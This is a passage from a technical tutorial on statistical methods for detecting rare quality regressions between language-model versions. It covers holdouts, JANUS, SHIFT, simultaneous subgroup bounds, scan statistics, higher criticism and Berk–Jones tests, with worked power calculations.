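Weights can also change how much each false alarm counts. *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (2015) gives an example from spatial statistics, where a false cluster counts for more if it covers a larger area. An operator could give more weight to false alarms that would trigger expensive investigations.

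### What a holdout costs in power

All these corrections assume that the operator can list every slice that might have been tested. An operator who looks at the scores, picks the worst slice and tests only that one has in effect tested them all, because the smallest p-value among 1,000 unchanged slices is typically about 0.07%.

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which subgroups to test after seeing the results. Their toolbox for evaluating medical-imaging models, *meval*, instead tests every subgroup that meets a minimum size and combines no more than a set number of properties, then applies Holm's procedure.

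If a search can choose from too many slices to count, the operator can test the slices it finds on a holdout, which is data the search did not use. Only the slices selected for this step then count towards the number of tests. However, neither the search nor the test can use all the data.

Suppose the operator in the running example uses half of each slice's requests to pick the ten slices with the largest falls, then tests those ten on the other half with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The affected slice is among the ten about 78% of the time, and when it is, the test detects the fall about 72% of the time. The overall power is 56%, compared with 74% when the operator uses all the data for 1,000 corrected tests. Picking five or twenty slices gives almost the same result.

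A holdout is therefore wasteful for a fixed list of this size. For an open-ended search, one alternative is to repeat the whole search on shuffled scores, which the next section covers. A live service can also use the next day's traffic as its holdout, which leaves all the existing data for the search but delays the alarm.

The holdout works only once. If an operator sees that a slice has failed, adjusts its definition and retests it on the same data, the holdout has become part of the search. Repeating a procedure every day creates another multiple-testing problem, which the section on continuous monitoring covers.

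### JANUS: decoys and a holdout

Repantis and colleagues, whose simulated audits appeared in the first section, call their procedure JANUS. It looks for properties of prompts associated with a single model's errors, but the same steps could be applied to a change between versions.

The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the prompt is long, and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout. For each property, JANUS computes the error rate of examples with the property minus the rate of those without it. It then creates decoys by picking properties from the list at random and shuffling their yes-or-no labels across the discovery examples. A decoy has the same number of "yes" labels as the original property, but any association with errors is due to chance.

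For L real properties and K decoys, JANUS estimates the fraction of false findings at a threshold τ as

(L / K) × (decoys with a difference of at least τ) / (real properties with a difference of at least τ).

It chooses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout. The holdout check is a reporting rule and has no p-value.

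The main test used 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. To make some questions harder, the researchers required three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model answered 102 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the others.

JANUS confirmed six of the ten candidate properties. Five involved the longer chains, so they were overlapping descriptions of the same weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. BH with a 10% limit selected the same six. The permutation test on the largest difference selected three, and BH with a 5% limit selected two.

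JANUS confirmed no slices on two public benchmarks. It tested seven properties on 150 multi-step reasoning questions from MuSiQue and 41 properties on 115 long-document questions from LongBench v2. BH and the permutation test also found none. SliceLine, which ranks slices without testing them, returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property was associated with an error rate 36 points lower in the discovery set but only 5 points lower in the holdout. Selection may have exaggerated the first figure, although this doesn't prove that the true difference is zero.

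To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding was false. The table gives the percentage of shuffles with at least one finding, with both methods set to a 10% limit.

| Audit | BH, before holdout | BH, after holdout | JANUS, before holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 table questions | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
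| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS made more false reports than BH in every case. Its high rate on LongBench v2 comes largely from using only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If no decoy reaches the largest difference among the real properties, the estimated fraction of false findings is zero. But if real properties and decoys behave alike, the largest of the 141 differences will belong to a real property 29% of the time (41/141). With 1,000 decoys, the rate before the holdout fell from about 23% to 10%. Repantis and colleagues found no advantage for decoys over standard permutation-based tests.

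The null results on the benchmarks are weak evidence because the audits had little statistical power. In the simulations described in the first section, half the examples had a property that raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%. JANUS needed an increase of 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, to confirm the property 80% of the time, with LongBench v2 at the upper end. It confirmed a 10-point increase in 3.3% of simulations for the table audit, 3.7% for MuSiQue and 1.5% for LongBench v2.

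Part of this loss comes from the 10-point minimum on the holdout. Even with unlimited data, a true difference of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, and smaller ones almost never would. For a larger difference δ, a minimum c and an error rate p₀ outside the slice, the approximate number of holdout examples needed is

z² / (δ − c)² × [ (p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π) ],

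where π is the fraction of examples with the property and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. With a 40% error rate outside the slice, a 20-point difference needs about 68 holdout examples if half of them have the property. If only one in a thousand has it, as in the running example, the holdout needs about 17,000. Passing the discovery step takes further data.

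## Testing whether any subgroup got worse, without a fixed list

A regression may affect a group of requests that isn't on any predefined list of slices. An omnibus test checks whether any subgroup got worse, where a subgroup is any set of requests definable by the available features. Features are recorded or computed properties of a request, such as its length, language or embedding. The test can detect a regression without identifying exactly which requests are affected.

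### The smallest group and the smallest drop that count

Singh and colleagues choose a minimum share ε and a tolerance τ, then test this null hypothesis:

No subgroup with a share of at least ε has a drop larger than τ.

Without a minimum share, a single prompt would count as a subgroup. Almost any update makes a model worse on some prompt, so the hypothesis that no subgroup got worse would nearly always be false, but the data could rarely prove it false. Without a tolerance, an operator with enough traffic would get alarms about drops of a tenth of a point. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of tolerance for a medical model's overall performance, based on what would matter clinically.

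Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum share that gives the smallest group at least 100 examples. Their experiments use 5%, which would exclude the affected slice in the running example because its share is only 0.1%. A 5% group containing the whole slice would fall by only 0.4 points. To include the slice itself, the operator would have to set the minimum share ε to 0.1%, which the slice just meets.

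Detecting that some subgroup got worse takes less data than identifying it, because the group tested only has to roughly match the affected requests. Suppose ten of the 1,000 slices drop by 10 points each. Testing every slice with a Bonferroni correction would find about one of them. Now suppose a search of earlier data has produced a group containing half of the affected requests and an equal number of unaffected ones. This group has 1,000 requests in each window and drops by 5 points, which a single test on fresh data would detect about 97% of the time.

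### How SHIFT learns a subgroup and tests it

Singh and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT. To test whether the model answers some requests worse than before, it takes these steps:

1. Split the requests from both periods into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit a model that predicts a request's probability of failure before the change, Z₀(x), from its features x. Fit another for the probability after the change, Z₁(x).
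3. Form a candidate subgroup from all requests for which Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) is larger than τ.
4. On the test part, estimate how far the candidate's average drop exceeds τ, with a correction for errors in the fitted models.
5. Give the test requests random weights many times to find how much the estimate varies by chance, and calculate a p-value from this.

The test part is a holdout, so the candidate counts as a single test. The correction for errors in the fitted models also matters. In one simulation where the model's failure rate had not changed for any kind of request, an uncorrected version of the test raised false alarms, while the corrected version kept them within the 5% limit.

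In a paired replay, a single model can predict the change in score from the prompt. The candidate subgroup is then the set of prompts whose predicted drop exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the operator can run McNemar's test on the test split.

The hardest step is learning the right candidate. With half of the running example's data in each part, the test part would contain 50 affected requests per window. If the candidate matched the affected slice exactly, the test would have about 90% power. But in the training part, the affected slice would account for only about 15 of some 5,000 failures after the change. A paired replay makes the slice easier to find, because the slice would account for about 11 of some 760 bad flips.

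### A change in traffic mix

The success rate of a group can fall even if the model is unchanged. Suppose a slice of coding requests contains short and long ones, and a new customer starts sending many long ones:

| | Short requests | Long requests | Success rate of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% of the slice, 95% succeed | 20% of the slice, 60% succeed | 88% |
| After, same model | 50% of the slice, 95% succeed | 50% of the slice, 60% succeed | 77.5% |
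| After, worse model | 50% of the slice, 95% succeed | 50% of the slice, 50% succeed | 72.5% |

In the second row, the slice's score has dropped by 10.5 points, but the model answers each kind of request as well as before, so rolling back to an earlier version would not help. In the third row, the model has also got worse at long requests, which adds another 5 points to the drop.

SHIFT separates the two causes. For a subgroup A, the rise in the failure rate equals

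(average of Z₁ − Z₀ over the new requests in A) + (average of Z₀ over the new requests in A − average of Z₀ over the old requests in A).

The first part is the change in how well the model answers, which Singh and colleagues call an outcome shift. The second is the change in which requests arrive, or covariate shift. Each has its own test and its own candidate subgroup. To find a candidate for the covariate shift, SHIFT trains a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, which reveals the kinds of request that have become more common. It then looks for a subgroup in which hard requests have become more common or easy ones less common.

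This search can report a false regression. Suppose more requests come from Europe and fewer from Asia, but requests from the two regions are equally difficult. A group defined as "hard requests from Europe and easy requests from Asia" will contain more hard requests, even though the regional change has no effect on quality. SHIFT avoids this by removing features unrelated to the loss before it searches.

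The separation also depends on which features the operator records. If the operator hadn't recorded request length in the coding example, the whole fall in the second row would appear to come from a worse model. A paired replay avoids this problem.

If SHIFT finds a subgroup, a second stage tests whether a simpler explanation, such as a change in one feature or a small set of features, could account for the drops in all subgroups to within the tolerance. Features that pass become candidates for investigation. Passing is weak evidence, because a test with little data will fail to rule out many wrong explanations.

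### SHIFT in simulations and on real data

In the simulation closest to a hidden regression, Singh and colleagues changed how the outcome depended on one of ten features, but only in a subgroup that made up 7.8% of the data. Overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points, too little to detect in an average over the 2,000 examples they used. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of 25 repetitions. Two general tests for differences between datasets, KCI and MMD, detected it in 26% and 6%. When the subgroup's inputs changed instead, SHIFT's detection rate was 94%, compared with 0% for KCI and 46% for MMD. These figures are rough because there were so few repetitions. The interval around the 56%, for example, is 42% to 70%.

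The real-data tests involved much larger groups. In one, Singh and colleagues used Nebraska census data to train a model that predicted from 34 features whether people had public health insurance. When they applied it to Louisiana, its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. SHIFT's outcome test found a subgroup, covering 50.6% of the Louisiana data, for which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Updating the model only for that subgroup raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by their likelihood of being insured, from 69.2 to 74.8. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 73.0 and made predictions worse for another subgroup.

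The other model predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. SHIFT found a 15.4-point drop in a group making up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients and traced it to the number of emergency visits. The two hospitals' data recorded this number differently. After the researchers corrected the difference, the covariate test no longer found a significant drop.

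Both cases show that subgroup tests can lead to useful repairs, but they provide little evidence about rare regressions, because overall accuracy had already fallen far enough for an ordinary test to detect the drop.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to calculate a confidence bound for every subgroup in a large class, such that all the bounds hold together with a chosen probability. To apply this method to regressions, an operator can subtract the new score from the old score on each replayed prompt, then average the differences within each group to get that group's observed drop.

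The method uses the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing prompts from the data with replacement. For each resample, it calculates how far every group's drop moves from the original estimate, rescales these movements for group size, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of the recorded values, t*, then gives a lower bound for each group G:

observed drop − t* × s(G) / (share of G)².

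The factor s(G) keeps small groups from dominating the maximum. For groups above a chosen share, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, like an ordinary confidence interval. Below that share, the margin widens much faster as groups get smaller. Cherian and Candès set the share at 1% in their experiments. At that setting, the affected slice in the running example would have a margin 100 times as wide as that of a 1% group, so the bound would be useless. Lowering the share to 0.1% solves this but widens the margins for larger groups.

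The operator can look through the results, choose any group in the class and still rely on its bound. Upper bounds work in the same way, so the operator can also show that a group has not dropped by more than a certain amount. A non-significant result from SHIFT doesn't rule out a larger drop.

In one example, Cherian and Candès examined prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 data points and 1,275 subgroups, they could state with 95% confidence that the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every subgroup of a certain width, and at least 83.0% of the time in every subgroup twice as wide. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In a simulation with 100 to 1,600 examples, bounds that should all have held together in 90% of trials did so in 81% to 88.5%.

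The guarantee also requires the class of subgroups to have a finite VC dimension, which limits how complicated the subgroups can be. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups in the class can pick out every possible subset. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because they can pick out any subset of two points, but no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. A class that allowed any set of prompts would have an infinite VC dimension.

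Cherian and Candès produce a list of affected groups by testing each group against the tolerance and applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They used this on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, with a 5-point tolerance. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for having a higher false positive rate than average. If there are too many groups to list, they suggest searching for a few and testing those on held-out data.

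### Scan statistics

Scan statistics come from public health. In the 1990s, Kulldorff developed a method that searches a map for clusters of disease by comparing the number of cases inside many overlapping circles with the number expected. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three hospitals. The rise may be too small to notice at any one hospital, and the total for the city dilutes it.

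Each subset S gets a score based on a likelihood ratio. This compares the probability of the data if the rate in S had risen by some factor with their probability if nothing had changed. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the logarithm of the ratio is

F(S) = C × log(C / B) + B − C,

where C is the observed number of cases and B the expected number. The score is zero if C is no larger than B. (Kulldorff's version compares the rate inside S with the rate outside it, which Neill says gives it low power when the affected region is large.)

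For language models, we can count failures instead of disease cases. Suppose each slice in the running example has long averaged 10 failures per 100 requests. After the change, the affected slice has about 30, which gives a score of 30 × log(3) + 10 − 30, or about 13. The highest score among the unaffected slices will typically be 4 or 5.

To find out how high the maximum could be by chance, the program simulates many datasets in which nothing has changed and repeats the whole search on each. The p-value is the fraction of simulated maxima that are at least as high as the real one. In a paired replay, the operator can create these datasets with the same kind of random swaps used in the permutation test on the largest fall.

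This calibration works for any automatic search, including slice discovery algorithms that use the scores to form groups. It doesn't need a holdout, because every simulated search can pick up chance patterns just as the real one can. However, the operator has to rerun the algorithm hundreds of times. A person who searches by hand can't do this and still needs a holdout.

Neill found a way to find the highest-scoring subset of N locations without scoring all 2^N subsets. The method sorts the locations by C/B, from highest to lowest, and scores only the top one, the top two, and so on. One of these N subsets always has the highest score, because if a subset includes one location but leaves out another with a higher ratio, removing the first or adding the second gives a score at least as high. When Neill also required the locations to be close together, the method detected emerging outbreaks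 two days earlier than existing methods.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, extended this approach to combinations of features. In their method, Bias Scan, a subgroup can include any set of values for each feature, so four features with five values each give (2⁵ − 1)⁴ subgroups, or about 920,000. Bias Scan finds the highest-scoring set of values for one feature while holding the others fixed, then does the same for the next feature, and repeats until the score stops rising. This search is fast but can miss the highest-scoring subgroup.

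The score measures whether the odds of an outcome in the subgroup are q times what a classifier predicted:

max over q of [ log(q) × Σyᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened. To look for a regression, an operator could let pᵢ be the old version's probability of failing on a request. In the affected slice, failures rise from 10% to 30%, so q is about 3.9. Bias Scan calculates its p-value by simulating outcomes from the predicted probabilities, which treats those probabilities as exact. If the operator has estimated them poorly, the scan may flag errors in the estimates as regressions.

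Zhang and Neill compared Bias Scan with lasso regression, a standard feature-selection method, by planting a bias in 100 observations. Lasso did better when the bias was in a single combination of two or three feature values. When the bias was spread over several related combinations, Bias Scan detected it about 60% of the time and lasso about 25%.

On the COMPAS data, Bias Scan found a subgroup of 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose predicted reoffending rate was 38% and whose actual rate was 21%. The subgroup included only women with risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, an irregular set that is hard to explain and may partly reflect chance. When Zhang and Neill held out half of the data in several datasets, the significant biases had the same direction in the held-out half but were smaller.

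### A larger search has less power

A search can be quick to run and still have very little power. If the scan in the running example scores only the 1,000 single slices, a slice needs about 24 failures to stand out from chance, and the affected slice reaches this about 92% of the time. (This is higher than the 74% for Bonferroni in the previous section because the normal failure rate is now assumed to be known.)

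If the scan instead allows any combination of slices, Neill's shortcut still requires scoring only 1,000 subsets. But even when nothing has changed, the best subset will contain about 300 slices that each had at least 12 failures by chance. Its score will be around 170, with a standard deviation of about 12. The regression adds only about 5 to that score, so the power falls to around 11%.

A search that is too narrow also loses power. Neill notes that searching over circular regions detects compact clusters well but long or irregular ones poorly. For prompts, a reasonable compromise is to combine only slices that are close together in a topic hierarchy or an embedding space.

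SHIFT doesn't explicitly penalise the number of possible subgroups, but a more flexible model needs more data to learn the right subgroup. In Cherian and Candès's method, a larger class of subgroups can only raise the largest chance movement in each resample, which widens the margins for every group.

| | SHIFT | Cherian and Candès | Scan statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The fitted models are accurate enough | The class of subgroups has a finite VC dimension | The simulations match an unchanged service |
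| Guarantee | Limits false alarms in large samples | All bounds hold together in large samples | Limits false alarms for the highest score |
| What it can locate | One learned subgroup, often only roughly | Any subgroup in the class whose bound exceeds the tolerance | The highest-scoring subset found |
| Can show that a subgroup is unharmed | No | Yes | No |

All three also assume that requests are independent, unless the operator resamples or shuffles related requests together.

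### Free-text prompts

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from medical, census and criminal-justice data, where each person has a fixed set of features and the correct outcome eventually becomes known. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their proposal because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler predictive models. They list finding the affected subgroups as an open problem.

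To use these methods on prompts, an operator must supply a score for each response and features computed from the prompt or its metadata. SHIFT can also learn directly from an embedding. Singh and colleagues tested this on online comments, each represented by 768 numbers. A toxicity classifier was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. SHIFT found evidence that differences in the mix of comments had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in a subgroup making up at least 5% of comments. It found no evidence that similar comments were classified less accurately when they mentioned women. The researchers then used GPT-4o and their own reading to describe the subgroup, which contained more discussion of politics, race and identity.

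Cherian and Candès's bounds require a simpler class of subgroups. Half-spaces, which divide the embedding space with a flat boundary, have a VC dimension of 769 when that space has 768 dimensions. This is finite, but the guarantee may be accurate only with a very large sample. Cherian and Candès also offer a version that weights examples smoothly instead of including or excluding them, which could give bounds for "prompts similar to this one". Its margins are again very wide for small groups, and the rescaling that would help takes too much computation.

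Scan statistics need features with a limited number of values. *Divisi* (2025) describes a tool that searches for subgroups defined by combinations of such features. To try it on prompts, the researchers clustered the words with a separate embedding model and, for each of the top 5,000 clusters, used the presence of any word from the cluster as a feature. In one analysis, the tool searched for prompts on which two models' responses differed in safety. The responses differed in safety on 15.9% of prompts overall but on 29% of a subgroup that asked for addresses. Because the search picked out this subgroup, an operator would need to check the 29% on new prompts.

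Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare two versions of a language model without a quality score. They group prompts by topic or with k-means and collect responses from both versions. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. Another model then tries to use the hypothesis to identify which version wrote each unlabelled response to held-out prompts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false discoveries across the groups.

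To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona, such as a particular attitude or belief. They tested 36 personas, four times each. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the persona correctly, even though it came from a group of prompts about other subjects. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, and confirmed a difference in 108 of 135 groups in one set of prompts.

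These changes appeared in most groups, so the results give little indication of how well the method would find a regression in 0.1% of traffic. The test also detects any consistent difference between the versions, including a harmless change of style or an improvement, so an operator would still have to score the responses in the flagged groups to find out whether they got worse.

A language model can also propose new hypotheses during testing. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own test prompts. For each hypothesis, the agent must choose a statistical test and a baseline before generating any prompts, and must keep both whenever it returns to that hypothesis, so it can't switch to a more favourable test after seeing the results.

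## Detecting effects that are both rare and weak

A regression can also affect several slices without being large in any of them. If ten of the 1,000 slices in the running example each drop by 10 points, a test with a Bonferroni correction usually finds at most one of them, because the evidence against the new version is spread over slices that look unremarkable individually.

Statisticians call such effects rare and weak. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of a biological attack. In its early stages, a few places in a region would report slightly more cases of some symptom than usual. Health officials don't know in advance which places, and want an alarm before any one place reports an extreme number.

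### From Tukey's example to higher criticism

The standard method for this problem began as a story in the statistician John Tukey's 1976 class notes at Princeton. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

Tukey proposed testing the whole set of results by comparing the fraction of significant tests with the fraction expected by chance. For N independent tests at significance level α, his score is

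√N × (fraction significant at α − α) / √( α(1 − α) ).

This score is the excess of significant results, measured in standard deviations. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more shows that at least some of the effects tested are real. The psychologist's score is about −0.4.

The 5% level is an arbitrary choice. A few strongly affected slices show up best at a strict level, such as 0.1%, and many weakly affected ones at a looser level. Donoho and Jin therefore calculate the score at every level and take the largest. They call the result higher criticism, after Tukey's name for the idea. The calculation has five steps:

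1. Calculate a p-value for each of the N slices.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the ith smallest.
3. For each i up to N/2, calculate √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √( p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎) ). This is Tukey's score with the significance level set at p₍ᵢ₎, where exactly i slices pass.
4. Take the largest of these scores. The modified version skips every p-value of 1/N or less.
5. Raise an alarm if the largest score exceeds a critical value.

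Searching over many levels gives chance more opportunities to produce a high score, so the critical value has to be higher than for a single level. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found the critical values by simulating unchanged data 100,000 times:

| False-alarm rate | Original version, 1,000 tests | Modified version, 1,000 tests | Modified version, 125,000 tests |
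|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.77 | 3.17 | 3.30 |
| 1% | 10.08 | 3.95 | 3.99 |
| 0.1% | 30.27 | 5.03 | 4.98 |

The original version needs much higher critical values because of the smallest p-value, whose score exceeds a large number t with a probability of about 1/t² even when nothing has changed. The modified version avoids this by ignoring the most extreme results, so it can miss a real change when those results contain the evidence.

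Simulation is a more reliable way to set the critical value than the formula for very large samples, √(2 log log N), which gives only 1.97 for 1,000 tests and would cause far too many false alarms. For independent tests with continuous p-values, *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases* (Zhang, Jin and Wu, 2017) also provides exact calculations and a free software package, SetTest.

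### The rare/weak model

To study how small a detectable effect can be, statisticians use a simple model. Each slice's measured fall, divided by its standard error, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In healthy slices the mean is 0. A fraction N^(−β) of the slices is affected, and in these the mean is

√( 2r × log N ),

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher β makes the affected slices rarer, and a higher r makes the drop in each one larger.

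This scaling keeps the problem difficult as N grows. The largest chance fall among N healthy slices is about √(2 log N) standard errors, so when r is below 1, a typical affected slice falls by less than the worst healthy one. When β is above 1/2, fewer than √N slices are affected, too few to shift the average noticeably.

The detection boundary comes from counting the slices that fall by more than some cut-off. Write the cut-off as √(2q log N). Leaving out factors that grow more slowly than any power of N, the numbers are:

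- healthy slices past the cut-off: N^(1 − q), with a chance variation of N^((1 − q)/2)
- affected slices past the cut-off: N^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²), when the cut-off is above the typical affected fall.

The regression is detectable if the second number outgrows the chance variation in the first. Their ratio is N raised to the power

(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

The exponent is largest when q = 4r, so the best cut-off is twice the typical fall in an affected slice. Fewer affected slices fall that far, but the number of healthy slices beyond the cut-off shrinks faster. The exponent there is r − (β − 1/2), so the count outgrows the noise if r is greater than β − 1/2.

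If r is above 1/4, twice the typical fall is beyond the range that healthy slices reach. Looking further out gains nothing, and the best cut-off is q = 1. The exponent is then positive if √r is greater than 1 − √(1 − β). Together, these give the detection boundary:

- for β between 1/2 and 3/4: r = β − 1/2
- for β between 3/4 and 1: r = (1 − √(1 − β))².

Above the boundary, the rates of false alarms and missed regressions can both approach zero as N grows. Below it, no test does better than guessing. Yuri Ingster proved this for a test that requires β and r in advance. Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without them.

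Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value, so its boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range of β. BH has the same boundary when used to decide whether anything has changed, so in theory higher criticism has an advantage over both when β is below 3/4. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails in large samples when β is above 1/2 and r is at most 1, because noise from the healthy slices outweighs the signal from the affected ones.

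Real drops vary in size, and scores aren't always normally distributed. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that higher criticism reaches the detection boundary in many other statistical models, including one where the affected values have a different spread from the rest. It is less clear how to adapt the method when each slice has several scores, such as correctness, refusals and tone.

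### Detecting a regression without locating it

Identifying the affected slices requires larger drops than detecting that some exist. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives two further boundaries. Identifying most of the affected slices with comparatively few mistakes requires r > β. Identifying all of them without including any healthy ones requires r > (1 + √(1 − β))².

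The last boundary marks where the two groups can be separated perfectly, which requires the smallest fall among the affected slices to exceed the largest fall among the healthy ones. The largest healthy fall is about √(2 log N). With N^(1 − β) affected slices, the smallest fall among them is typically √(2(1 − β) log N) below their average. Adding these two distances gives the required average fall.

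With ten affected slices out of 1,000, the fraction is 1%, or 1,000^(−2/3), so β is 2/3. One standard error is 4.2 points in the running example, which gives:

| Goal | Required r | Required fall in standard errors | Required drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that some slices got worse | 0.17 | 1.5 | about 6 points |
| Name most of the affected slices | 0.67 | 3.0 | about 13 points |
| Name all of them and no others | 2.49 | 5.9 | about 25 points |

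A larger example shows that it can be possible to detect a change without being able to identify which tests shifted. In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin shifted 1,000 of a million tests by 2.04 standard errors. About 22 of the unshifted tests will exceed 4.08 standard errors, twice that shift, by chance. About 21 of the shifted tests will exceed it too. The total of 43 is more than four standard deviations above the 22 expected by chance, so something has clearly changed. But about half of the 43 are unshifted tests, and the rest are only 2% of the tests that really shifted. A looser cut-off would catch more of the shifted tests, but they would be far outnumbered by unshifted ones.

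Identifying a few affected slices is easier than identifying most of them. Drawing on work by Cai and Sun, *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) describes a region in which a method can reliably pick out some but not all of the real effects.

Detecting a regression can be useful even before anyone has located it. An operator can delay a release, or collect more data on the slices with the smallest p-values. If ten slices each drop by 10 points, about 15 slices will have a p-value below 1%, and about five of those will be among the ten. A random selection of 15 slices would usually contain none of the ten. *Higher criticism* (Li and Siegmund, 2014) also discusses a method by Meinshausen and Rice that uses such scores to calculate a lower bound on the number of real effects without identifying them.

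### What the boundaries mean for 1,000 slices

The boundaries describe what happens as the number of slices grows without limit. At 1,000 slices, a drop just above the detection boundary (the exact value is 6.4 points) is still almost undetectable. The next table gives the number of slices expected to pass three cut-offs.

| Cut-off for the p-value | No regression (standard deviation) | Ten drops of 6.4 points | Ten drops of 10 points |
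|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 (6.9) | 54.1 | 56.8 |
| 1% | 10 (3.1) | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 (1.0) | 1.8 | 3.7 |

At the 1% cut-off, the 6.4-point drops add about two slices to the ten expected by chance. This excess is 0.7 standard deviations, but higher criticism needs 3.17 to raise an alarm. Even the 10-point drops produce an average excess of only 2.7 standard deviations at the 0.1% cut-off.

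The theory becomes accurate only when the number of tests is very large. Donoho and Jin (2004) consider ten billion tests, of which 100,000 are shifted by 1.5 standard errors. These shifts are above the detection boundary, but Donoho and Jin calculate an expected excess of only 2.3 standard deviations, below their approximate critical value of 2.5. They left open whether the theory describes small samples well enough for the applications they had in mind.

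For ten affected slices out of 1,000, three ways of testing for any regression have roughly the following power at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Drop in each of the ten slices | Average over all requests | Bonferroni | Modified higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points | 12% | 20% | about 15% |
| 10 points | 18% | 66% | about 50% |

Higher criticism does better than the average but no better than Bonferroni. Its theoretical advantage at β = 2/3 is tiny, with a boundary of 6.4 points compared with Bonferroni's 6.7. The 10-point drops are also large enough that most of the evidence lies in the very smallest p-values, which the modified version skips. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) likewise found that a test based on the single largest result had similar power to higher criticism in all its settings with β above 1/2.

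### Berk–Jones and related tests

Several other tests compare the sorted p-values with what chance would produce. They reach the same boundary in theory but can differ greatly in practice. Higher criticism treats the number of slices past a cut-off as normally distributed. This approximation is poor at strict cut-offs, where chance might produce one slice or none, which is why the original version has high critical values.

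The Berk–Jones test replaces the normal approximation with a likelihood ratio. In the modified form that Li and Siegmund propose, each term is

√( 2 × [ i × log( i / (N × p₍ᵢ₎) ) + N × p₍ᵢ₎ − i ] ),

and the test takes the largest term for which i is greater than N × p₍ᵢ₎. Inside the square brackets is the Poisson score from Neill's scan statistic, applied here to the number of slices with suspiciously small p-values. The observed count is i and the expected one is N × p₍ᵢ₎.

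Li and Siegmund calculated the power of both methods for 1,000 independent tests and confirmed the results by simulation. The table adds figures for Bonferroni and for a simple average of the 1,000 results. All four methods have a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Affected slices | Fall in each | Simple average | Bonferroni | Original higher criticism | Modified Berk–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 2.5 standard errors (11 points) | 24% | 54% | 68% | 90% |
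| About 5 | 4 standard errors (17 points) | 5% | 86% | 89% | 87% |

All the methods except the average do about equally well when five slices are strongly affected, but Berk–Jones does much better than the others when 20 are weakly affected. Li and Siegmund explain that higher criticism gets most of its power from the single smallest p-value, so it makes poor use of evidence spread over many slices.

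Zhang and colleagues similarly found, using exact calculations, that higher criticism was the best choice for rare effects and that Berk–Jones was more robust across different patterns. A third option, Walther's average likelihood ratio, adds up the evidence from all cut-offs instead of using only the strongest. Donoho and Jin report in their 2015 review that it compares well with the other two in finite samples.

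An operator who doesn't know how many slices a regression will affect could reasonably use Berk–Jones as the omnibus test and Bonferroni or BH to identify the affected slices. If either result can trigger an alarm, the operator has to divide the false-alarm allowance between the two tests.

### Overlapping slices

The critical values above assume that the slices are independent. If slices overlap, chance alone can produce many small p-values at once, which looks like a widespread regression.

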